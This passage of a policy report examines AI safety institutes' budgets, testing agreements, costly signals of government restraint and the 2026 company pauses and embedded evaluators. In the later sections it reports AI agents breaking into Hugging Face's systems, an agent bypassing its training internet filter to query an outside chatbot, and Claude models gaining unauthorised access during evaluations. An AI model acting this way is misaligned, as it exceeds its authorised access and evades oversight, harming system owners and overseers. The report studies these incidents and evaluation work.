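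All six companies that signed the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so the accord did not cover any company that had broken its promise to publish one. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

The accord is easier to check than clause IV of the Seoul text, because an outsider can find out whether a company has appointed an auditor or set up a committee much more easily than whether it ignored a threshold. It also covers a weak point in the companies' frameworks. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the median for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Google, Meta and xAI each scored 10% on external audits, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal ones, so an auditor would be a real change for these companies.

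Anthropic, which scored 75% on external audits, had less to change. It had already promised roughly yearly third-party reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk report on time without judging whether the model was safe to release. If the accord's auditors work the same way, a racing company could pass every audit, and its signature would reveal little. If auditors could examine the test results and publish an opinion on them, clause IV would be much easier to check, and a company that meant to ignore its own thresholds would have more reason to refuse to sign.

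## Money, institutes and testing access behind the declarations

Auditors can check an AI company's promises only if somebody employs people who know how to test its models. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test models at the time of the Bletchley summit, and both have funded one since. Unlike a signature, an institute costs money every year, so a rival can ask whether a government that did not intend restraint would also pay for one.

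### Budgets in London and Washington

The British government built its AI Safety Institute from a four-month-old taskforce. According to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. It now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use them too, so only part of that sum pays for testing.

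The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, according to the Mint opinion column *AI oversight*. That would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year. Ministers added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gave a larger figure, describing the Budget as putting another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the institute, £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". The institute gets about a quarter of the £500 million.

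Most of this is an installment cost, and successive governments have kept paying it. The Conservatives founded the institute, Labour kept it, and Andy Burnham's government increased its funding within four months of taking office in July 2026. The funding is therefore better evidence of a lasting British policy than any one government's signature.

The American institute has had less money and more upheaval. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced plans to turn it into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

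The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the tasks the government had given the centre would cost up to $84 million. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

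Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. NIST (2026) requested an increase for the centre from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for the 2027 financial year, but the centre's allocation in late November was still about $10 million, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

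### What survived the new names

Other governments set up similar bodies. Nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, where participants announced about $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The members kept the network going after the change of American president. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes already had.

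The International AI Safety Report also continued. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the full report before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The British institute hosts the secretariat, so Britain bears much of the cost. Other governments mainly nominate an expert to the advisory panel, which a government racing to develop AI can do as easily as one showing restraint.

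The agreements on testing access have expanded. Ten countries, the EU and a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. The British minister told Parliament that the governments had committed to developing their own testing "depending on their circumstances". The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models.

The American institute turned this into formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. After the change of administration, officials renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

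Under these agreements, officials can test a model before and after its public release. Developers may also provide versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). If a released model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testing that version would measure only how well it refuses. Testing a version without safeguards can show what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

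Neither institute can stop a release. The British government said from the start that its institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions" and would not certify any system as safe. A company that signs an agreement therefore risks an awkward finding but can still release the model. It also gets free testing by specialists and can tell customers and politicians that the government has examined its product. xAI signed in the same year that the Future of Life Institute graded it F overall for safety, so the agreements don't seem to screen out companies with poor records.

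The centre's work with Scale AI began in February 2025 and also continued through both changes of name. In October 2026 Scale published the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half correctly, and the best about two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when models recognised a question as potentially harmful, they usually answered it.

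### Why a racing government would pay too

A government trying to win an AI race needs to know what the newest models can do. An institute gives it early warning of new hacking techniques, an idea of which companies are ahead, and staff who understand the technology well enough to advise the armed forces. If the institute tests models from foreign companies, the government also learns something about a rival. It gets these benefits whether or not it intends to slow down.

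NIST justified its request for more money almost entirely as a way to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". When Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, he gave it the task of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration says openly that it intends to win, but it still pays for a testing centre and has signed more testing agreements than its predecessor.

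The industry has also lobbied for the spending. techUK asked for more money for the British institute in its pre-Budget submission and later called the increase a "welcome win". In the United States, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely ask a government to fund something they expect to slow them down, although some may prefer competent testers to clumsy regulation.

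Suppose 90% of restrained governments with the means would fund an institute, as would 70% of racing governments with the means. An observer who initially thought there was a 40% chance that a government was restrained would raise that to 46% after seeing it fund an institute. In the earlier example, a signature on a summit declaration raised it slightly less, to 43%.

British spending shows the same mixture of motives. The 2025 Spending Review set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British AI companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026). That is about twice the institute's £240 million. In June 2026 a minister cited a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chip (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The £1.1 billion would fund the institute at its present budget for more than 16 years.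 A restrained government might also want its own chips, to depend less on foreign suppliers, so the comparison doesn't show that Britain is racing. But the institute's budget alone gives a lopsided picture of British AI spending.

### Publishing what the testers find

If a government keeps publishing its institute's findings about dangerous models and funding outside researchers, that should count as stronger evidence of restraint than the size of the institute's budget. A government in an AI race would also like to learn about dangerous models, but in private. It would have less use for published findings that alarm voters, give its critics something to quote or make its own companies look reckless, and little reason to fund outside researchers whom it could not easily silence.

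The British institute's most prominent publication of 2026 was Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The two directors told Burnham that, on the current course, AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. They wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" today's safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November and quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the same day.

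The letter contains no promise, but by publishing it Burnham made it a little harder for his government to relax its position later. If ministers decided next year to help a British company release a risky model quickly, the opposition could quote the directors' words against them. Voters are more likely to understand that contradiction than a lapsed ambition about risk thresholds.

However, the letter also helped Burnham, because a warning from his own experts supports his campaign for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. As with the Call for Control, a country with few leading AI developers can be frank about the danger with fairly little to lose. The letter would be stronger evidence if it had criticised something the British government was doing.

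Burnham's role in the timing also matters because a government in an AI race could publish the findings that suited it and hold back the rest, without outsiders knowing what was missing. Requiring the institute to publish within a fixed time, whatever it finds, would remove most of that choice.

The institute's work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to interpret. In 2026 it found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives people who defend banks and hospitals an estimate of how long they have before a restricted ability becomes available to anyone. But a racing government might be happy to publish the same finding, because it could use it to argue that rivals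 are catching up and there is no time for caution.

The grants for outside researchers are a small but useful piece of evidence. After its change of name, the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Dozens of independent teams are harder to control than one office in a ministry. But the institute chooses the topics, and a project on protecting power grids from AI-assisted attack would interest any government.

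The American centre is roughly comparable, since it does similar work under similar agreements. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular models. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

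Some of the silence may have innocent causes. IFP estimated that sharing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry would alone cost $10.2 million a year, slightly more than the centre's whole allocation. An office with no permanent head may also struggle to approve reports, and some results would help attackers if published.

Still, publication probably distinguishes restrained governments from racing ones better than funding does. Suppose that, among governments with an institute, 60% of restrained ones regularly publish findings that embarrass them, but only 20% of racing ones do. An observer who put the chance that a government was restrained at 46% after seeing its institute would raise it to 72% after seeing such findings, and lower it to 30% if none appeared. If half of the racing governments also published, because the findings mostly embarrassed someone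 else, the chance would rise only to 51%. The British letter seems closer to this case.

### The investment announced at the summits

The sums for testing are tiny compared with the money that governments and companies promised for building AI at the same summits. At Paris, France announced €109 billion of investment and the European Commission launched InvestAI, through which it hopes to raise €200 billion. CEPA describes the summit as a contest over who could fund computing power, and gives Project Stargate, a private $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI, as the American example. Trump had announced Stargate three weeks before the summit, not after it as CEPA says. At New Delhi, companies pledged over $250 billion for AI infrastructure and venture capital firms around $20 billion, according to Business Standard (2026).

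Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about 8,000 times the combined yearly budgets of the British and American institutes. Some of the money pays for things such as warehouses, but most of the increase is for data centres and chips.

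| Sum | Purpose | Who pays | Pledged or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million a year | UK institute | British government | Current yearly budget |
| £120 million | UK institute, extra | British government | Announced October 2026 |
| $10 million a year | US centre | US government | Current yearly allocation |
| $28.0 million | US centre, 2027 | US government | Requested |
| €109 billion | AI in France, mainly data centres | Mostly private and foreign investors | Pledged February 2025 |
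| €200 billion | InvestAI | EU, member states and companies | Target announced February 2025 |
| $500 billion | Stargate | OpenAI and its partners | Ambition, over four years |
| Over $250 billion | AI infrastructure, New Delhi | Companies | Pledged February 2026 |
| $410 billion | Four companies' capital spending, 2025 | The companies | Spent |
| About $725 billion | The same, 2026 | The companies | Planned, partly spent |

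Testing a model costs far less than building the data centres that train it, so the ratio is not a fair measure of sincerity. The gap does matter if testers can't afford to test properly. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can underestimate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If testing budgets stay flat while models become more expensive to examine, testers will miss more over time.

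Those who make investment pledges often gain from exaggerating them, since a president hosting a summit wants an impressive total and a company wants to look like a future leader. Totals may include projects that investors had already planned, or money that depends on later decisions about power supply and planning permission. A rival should therefore treat a pledge of €109 billion much like a pledge of restraint, as a claim to check later. Capital spending is easier to believe because listed companies must report it to their shareholders every quarter.

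Actual spending on data centres is inconclusive evidence of racing. Racing governments will nearly always welcome it, but so will many restrained ones, because hospitals, banks and shops need computing power to use existing models. Suppose 95% of racing governments and 60% of restrained ones back very large AI investments. An observer who thought a government had a 40% chance of being restrained would lower that to 30% after seeing it back such an investment. If the government had also signed a summit declaration, the estimate would be about 32%, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent, so the net effect would still be to worry a rival.

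The rival also has to consider who decided to spend the money. Washington did not set the four companies' budgets, and a change of government would not cancel them. But American officials influence how quickly the companies can build, and Trump has backed a rapid expansion of data centres. A planner in Beijing estimating how powerful American models will be in two years may care little whether the money came from a ministry or from shareholders.

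The spending also makes later restraint more expensive. If a company owns $10 billion of chips that lose their value over five years, leaving them idle for six months wastes about $1 billion. It could use the chips to serve customers during a pause in training and recover some of the loss, but investors would still not have the growth they paid for.

In the earlier example, being believed was worth 4 units to a restrained government, and a six-month pause in its largest training runs cost it 3. If idle machines add 2 to the cost, the pause costs a restrained government 5 and a racing government 10, up from 8. Racing governments still would not copy this signal, but restrained governments would send it only if their rivals offered more in return.

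## What a costly signal of restraint on AI would require

A government that pauses its AI training to show restraint is trying to reassure its rivals, and scholars of international relations have found that reassurance is difficult even in ordinary arms races.

### Why reassurance is harder than threat

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of reassurance. In it, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate with a cooperative rival, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit it. Neither state knows which type the other is, so one that makes a friendly gesture risks being exploited. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take that risk.

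Suppose a government is thinking of halving its largest training runs in the hope that its rival will follow:

| Government | Gain if the rival follows | Loss if the rival races on | Gesture is worthwhile if the chance of the rival following is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Racing | 6 | 8 | 57% |

The racing government gains less if its rival follows, because it dislikes slowing down even when both do, and loses more if the rival doesn't, because it gives up a lead that it meant to use. If each government sees a 40% chance that the rival will follow, the restrained one expects a net gain of 2.2 and makes the gesture, while the racing one expects a net loss of 2.4 and doesn't. Below 23% neither would make the gesture, and above 57% both would, so it is informative only when the risk that the rival won't follow is high enough to deter a racing government.

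The model case is Mikhail Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever NATO did. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, while one that only wanted security could spare them more easily. Western intelligence agencies could also count the tanks as they left. Kydd argues that Gorbachev won American cooperation only when he took costly steps, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

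The Soviet economy was struggling, so a hostile government might also have cut troops to save money. But it could have saved money by cutting units far from NATO and keeping its forward tanks. Gorbachev's choice of divisions was therefore better evidence of his intentions than the number of troops.

Scholars disagree about how often states can send such signals. Some realists think states must assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain. Others think a peaceful state can always find a gesture costly enough to be believed but not too dangerous to make.

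Yoder thinks reassurance is possible but generally harder than showing a willingness to fight, partly because power shifts. A rising state has to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims, because stronger states might otherwise try to stop its rise. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later. In the early 2000s, American observers struggled to tell whether China cooperated because it accepted the existing order or because it was waiting until it was stronger. A willingness to fight is easier to show, since a rising state that is ready to fight today will be even more ready as its power grows.

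On this reasoning, Gorbachev could reassure other states more easily than the leader of a country pulling ahead in AI could. The Soviet Union was in decline, so other states would become less vulnerable to it over time even if its intentions were bad. They would become more vulnerable to a country whose lead in AI was growing.

A state's motives are also harder to read when it is trying to reassure a rival. States in a quarrel usually want their rivals to know what they care about most, so they can win concessions on it. A state offering reassurance has reason to attribute its unfriendly acts to a goal the rival cares little about. Nazi Germany explained its expansion in the 1930s as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. A government racing to build military AI could similarly present a new data centre as a project for hospitals and chatbots.

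However, Haynes and Yoder find in *Offsetting Uncertainty* that uncertainty sometimes helps. In their model, when states disagree about what counts as cooperation and each is unsure what the other wants, both have more reason to behave honestly. For example, one government might see releasing a powerful AI model for anyone to download as generous, and another might see it as reckless. If a government racing to build AI doesn't know which view its rival takes, it can't be sure how to appear cooperative.

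### When a lead outgrows the promise

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it seemed likely to gain an overwhelming lead through AI. Such a lead may prove impossible, but an adversary that feared it might attack first to prevent it. By restraint they mean not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if the United States easily could. This would not necessarily require it to slow its AI work. Their reasoning still applies to promises to slow down, because a government racing to develop AI also gains by making a promise that others believe and later breaking it.

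One difficulty, the power shift problem, is that a cost large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once it has powerful AI. A government might hesitate to forfeit $100 billion now but give it up with little regret if AI made its economy several times larger.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. An election may bring in new leaders, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest show that even a small doubt about a government's future intentions can lead a rival to attack. If the rival would lose 20 units by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it will refrain from attacking only while it puts the chance of domination at 20% or less. Suppose the rival is certain that the United States is restrained today but sees a 5% chance each year of a lasting change for the worse. The cumulative chance reaches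 19% after four years and 23% after five.

In Patell and Guest's model, as in the earlier example, a payment that the sender never recovers fails to signal restraint. Suppose the attack would also cost the United States 20, and an aggressive American government would value domination at 60. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the attack, but an aggressive one would pay up to 80, because it could also dominate later. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

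A penalty above 60 for breaking the promise would make even an aggressive government keep its word, but the rival still could not tell whether the government was aggressive. The rival could tell only if an aggressive government preferred fighting at once to leaving its lead unused.

Patell and Guest doubt that breaking a promise would by itself bring such a large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and a country with an overwhelming lead might care little about its later dealings with others. It would still lose some goodwill, but they think the loss is probably too small to make the promise credible.

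Real rivals have less to fear than the rival in this model because they are unsure whether an overwhelming lead is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would then abuse that lead. If a rival put the chance of each at 50%, the combined risk would be 12.5%, already below the 20% at which the rival would attack. Patell and Guest therefore think that several modest measures together might be enough. A rival that expects to catch up would also need reassurance only until it did.

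### Four tests for a signal

These arguments suggest four tests for a signal of restraint:

- A racing sender should lose more by sending it than a restrained one.
- Rivals should be able to see that the sender has sent it and is keeping to it.
- A new government should find it hard to reverse.
- It should still work if the sender pulls far ahead.

The table applies them to five measures:

| Measure | Costs a racing sender more? | Can rivals see it? | Hard to reverse? | Works after a large lead? |
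|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and inspection of computing power | Yes, because it exposes hidden work | Large sites, yes; what the chips are doing, only partly | No, but rivals would notice | Mainly as early warning |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Yes, if they have wide access | Only if they can publish | No | Doubtful |
| Binding penalties | Yes, if inspectors can detect breaches | The rule, yes; breaches, only with inspection | Depends on the law or treaty | Only if others can still punish the sender |
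| Money held in escrow | Yes, if inspectors can detect breaches | Yes | Yes, until the sender gets it back | Only if the sum grows too |
| Limits built into chips | Yes | Not reliably yet | Possibly | Possibly |

Verification matters to every row. For a penalty or a deposit, it determines how likely cheating is to be caught, and without it a disclosure is only another claim.

Patell and Guest, drawing on two research reports from 2025, say that a country promising restraint would have to prove two things. One is that its known AI systems cannot or will not do what it promised to avoid. They describe the technology for checking this as relatively new, and it is harder to use when a country wants to keep its methods secret. Anyone with a model's files can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests, so inspectors would need to confirm that nobody had altered the model since they examined it.

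The country would also have to prove that it has no powerful systems its rivals don't know about. That might mean tracking large amounts of computing power nationwide to rule out secret data centres.

On this evidence, rivals could probably check the location and size of large data centres well before they could check what the chips inside are doing. The largest sites need huge power connections and are visible from space. An agreement could start with a declared list of these sites and inspectors who count the chips. The list would also help spies and saboteurs find the sites.

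A government can also expel inspectors, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors in December 2002. Other countries knew at once that something was wrong, nearly four years before North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In AI, rivals might have only months to respond to such a warning.

Patell and Guest's example for penalties is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned a month later, though Russia and China disputed their validity. A similar rule for AI would remove one way to delay punishment, but the countries most in need of restraint would be the United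 States and China, which are much harder to sanction than Iran.

Limits built into chips could be harder to escape. Engineers have proposed secure mechanisms in AI hardware that could enforce agreed rules, such as a ban on certain uses. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. Even then, a chip might block an obviously dangerous task but allow ordinary research that leads to a new weapon, and an AI system that follows the limits might help design a successor that doesn't follow them.

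Some measures are meant mainly to help restraint survive a change of government. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require consultation before any American first strike and tighten the rules that let presidents limit reporting of covert operations. A later president could still ignore such laws or try to repeal them, but would face people with a legal right to object. These changes could also backfire. If the United States suddenly wrote new rules for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that it was about to acquire them.

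### What a bond would cost

A bond shows how far money can help. Suppose a government deposits money with a neutral third party and loses it if inspectors catch it breaking its promise, and that inspectors detect 80% of breaches. Over the life of the promise, the government gives up 5% of the deposit in interest and other uses of the money. As in the earlier examples, being believed is worth 4 units to a restrained government.

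To deter a racing government, the bond multiplied by 0.8 must exceed what the government would gain by cheating. Earlier, that gain was 6. A large AI lead could make it ten times as high or more:

| Racing government's gain | Bond must exceed | Cost to a restrained government | Does the signal work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.38 | Yes, easily |
| 60 | 75 | 3.75 | Yes, narrowly |
| 100 | 125 | 6.25 | No |

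In the last case, a restrained government would pay 6.25 to gain 4, so it would refuse too. These figures leave out the racing government's cost of tying up the money. Including it would reduce the largest bond to about 118, which would still cost a restrained government 5.9.

With these numbers, the bond fails once the racing government's gain exceeds 64. If inspectors detected only half of all breaches, the limit would fall to 40, and if they detected one in five, it would fall to 16. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller bond to work.

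At a gain of 60, a restrained government keeps only 0.25 units of benefit after paying 3.75. If inspectors had even a 1% chance of wrongly declaring a breach, a bond of 75 would cost it another 0.75 on average, and it would refuse to post the bond. Doubling the length of the promise would also double the cost of tying up the money, so the government would have to benefit more from being believed.

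Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the deposit. A government could house many chips in a country it had little control over and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the government broke its promise. The deposit would cost much less to maintain because the government could still use the chips. If the cost fell from 5% to 1%, a bond of 125 would cost a restrained government 1.25, and the signal would work again.

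Depositing chips abroad would also solve a problem with depositing money. A government that gets its money back on a fixed date can wait until then and cheat the next day, but it could leave chips abroad indefinitely. An aggressive government might still try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it moved against its rival, before the host could destroy the chips.

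Power shifts remain a problem for any deposit. A deposit of 75 deters a government from racing for a gain of 60, but if the gain later rises to 100, the government will cheat and accept the expected loss of 60. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

If a penalty is large enough to make both sincere and insincere governments comply, compliance doesn't show which kind a government is. A bond has this problem, so a rival would have little reason to trust the government once it got its chips back.

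If the rival trusts less, the bond can be smaller. Yoder notes that a declining state can keep up limited containment whatever the rising state does, which leaves a hostile state less to gain by hiding its hostility. Export controls on AI chips could serve as this containment. If permanent controls cut a racing government's gain from 60 to 40, a bond just above 50 would be enough, and it would cost a restrained government about 2.5. But the controls would also reduce what a restrained government gains from being believed. If that gain fell to 2, the government would again refuse to post the bond.

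### The pauses of 2026

Governments have not tried any of these bonds, but AI companies did hold back some of their work in 2026. In July, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

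In September another agent bypassed the filter on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later it emerged that the company had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

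In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests and later restarted them with new controls. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

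| Step | What prompted it | Who could check it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face break-in | Mainly its own staff | Two weeks, and a delay to its largest planned run |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent that evaded its internet filter | Mainly its own staff | An open-ended delay |
| No October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Anyone could see there was no release; only insiders knew why | Sales and possibly a lead over rivals |
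| Anthropic's pauses | Break-ins during evaluations | Outside testers could see their own work stop; mainly staff could see the rest | Several weeks of some training and tests |

All four steps look more like responses to incidents than signals of a general willingness to hold back. A company racing its rivals would also have had good reasons to take them, since its agents might break into something else and customers do not want a model that ignores its instructions. It would also have had to consider the risk of legal action. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, argues that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI on decisions such as how quickly to resume training after an incident. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss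 of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Suppose that, after a serious incident, 95% of restrained companies and 75% of racing ones would pause. An observer who thought there was a 40% chance that a company was restrained would raise that to 46% if it paused and lower it to 12% if it carried on. Failing to pause after an accident is therefore stronger evidence of racing than pausing is of restraint.

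A pause without an accident would be stronger evidence. If 30% of restrained companies and only 3% of racing ones would pause without an accident, seeing such a pause would raise the observer's belief that the company is restrained to 87%. None of the pauses in the table was of this kind. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came closest, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had reached the public.

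The direct cost of the short pauses was probably small. By the earlier estimate, $10 billion of idle chips would lose about $77 million of value in two weeks. Delaying new models costs more, but outsiders can't easily tell how long those models would have taken without a pause.

A rival government would find the pauses still harder to interpret. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore take an OpenAI pause as evidence of Washington's intentions, even though no official had ordered it and OpenAI could end it without government approval.

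### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both pledges followed incidents at their companies, and both were easy to make. Whether they could serve as signals depended on how much access evaluators would get, because a company with something to hide would lose more from wide access than one with nothing to hide.

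Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the British AI Security Institute's budget. But a company that was racing to build AI could also pay that much to protect its reputation. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

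Anthropic later agreed to stronger terms with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with them except user data, legal material and details of how its models are built. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to remove information only in narrow, predefined categories.

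OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations that study AI safety:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; talks to approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
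| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its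 own safety commitments.

The terms do protect some of Apollo's independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its two reports, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

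The difference between the two companies' terms is only weak evidence about them. OpenAI may have had more to hide, or it may have worried about trade secrets and a growing number of lawsuits. Anthropic has also excluded some subjects, and the outside work is voluntary for both companies.

Evaluators have published criticism before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about overall risk. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new weaknesses. A company that keeps inviting such evaluators back exposes itself to criticism that would be more damaging if it had more to hide.

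It is less clear how much they can find. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the team investigating the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators said that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. In the bond example, the detection rate could be 80% or 20% depending on how much investigators can find.

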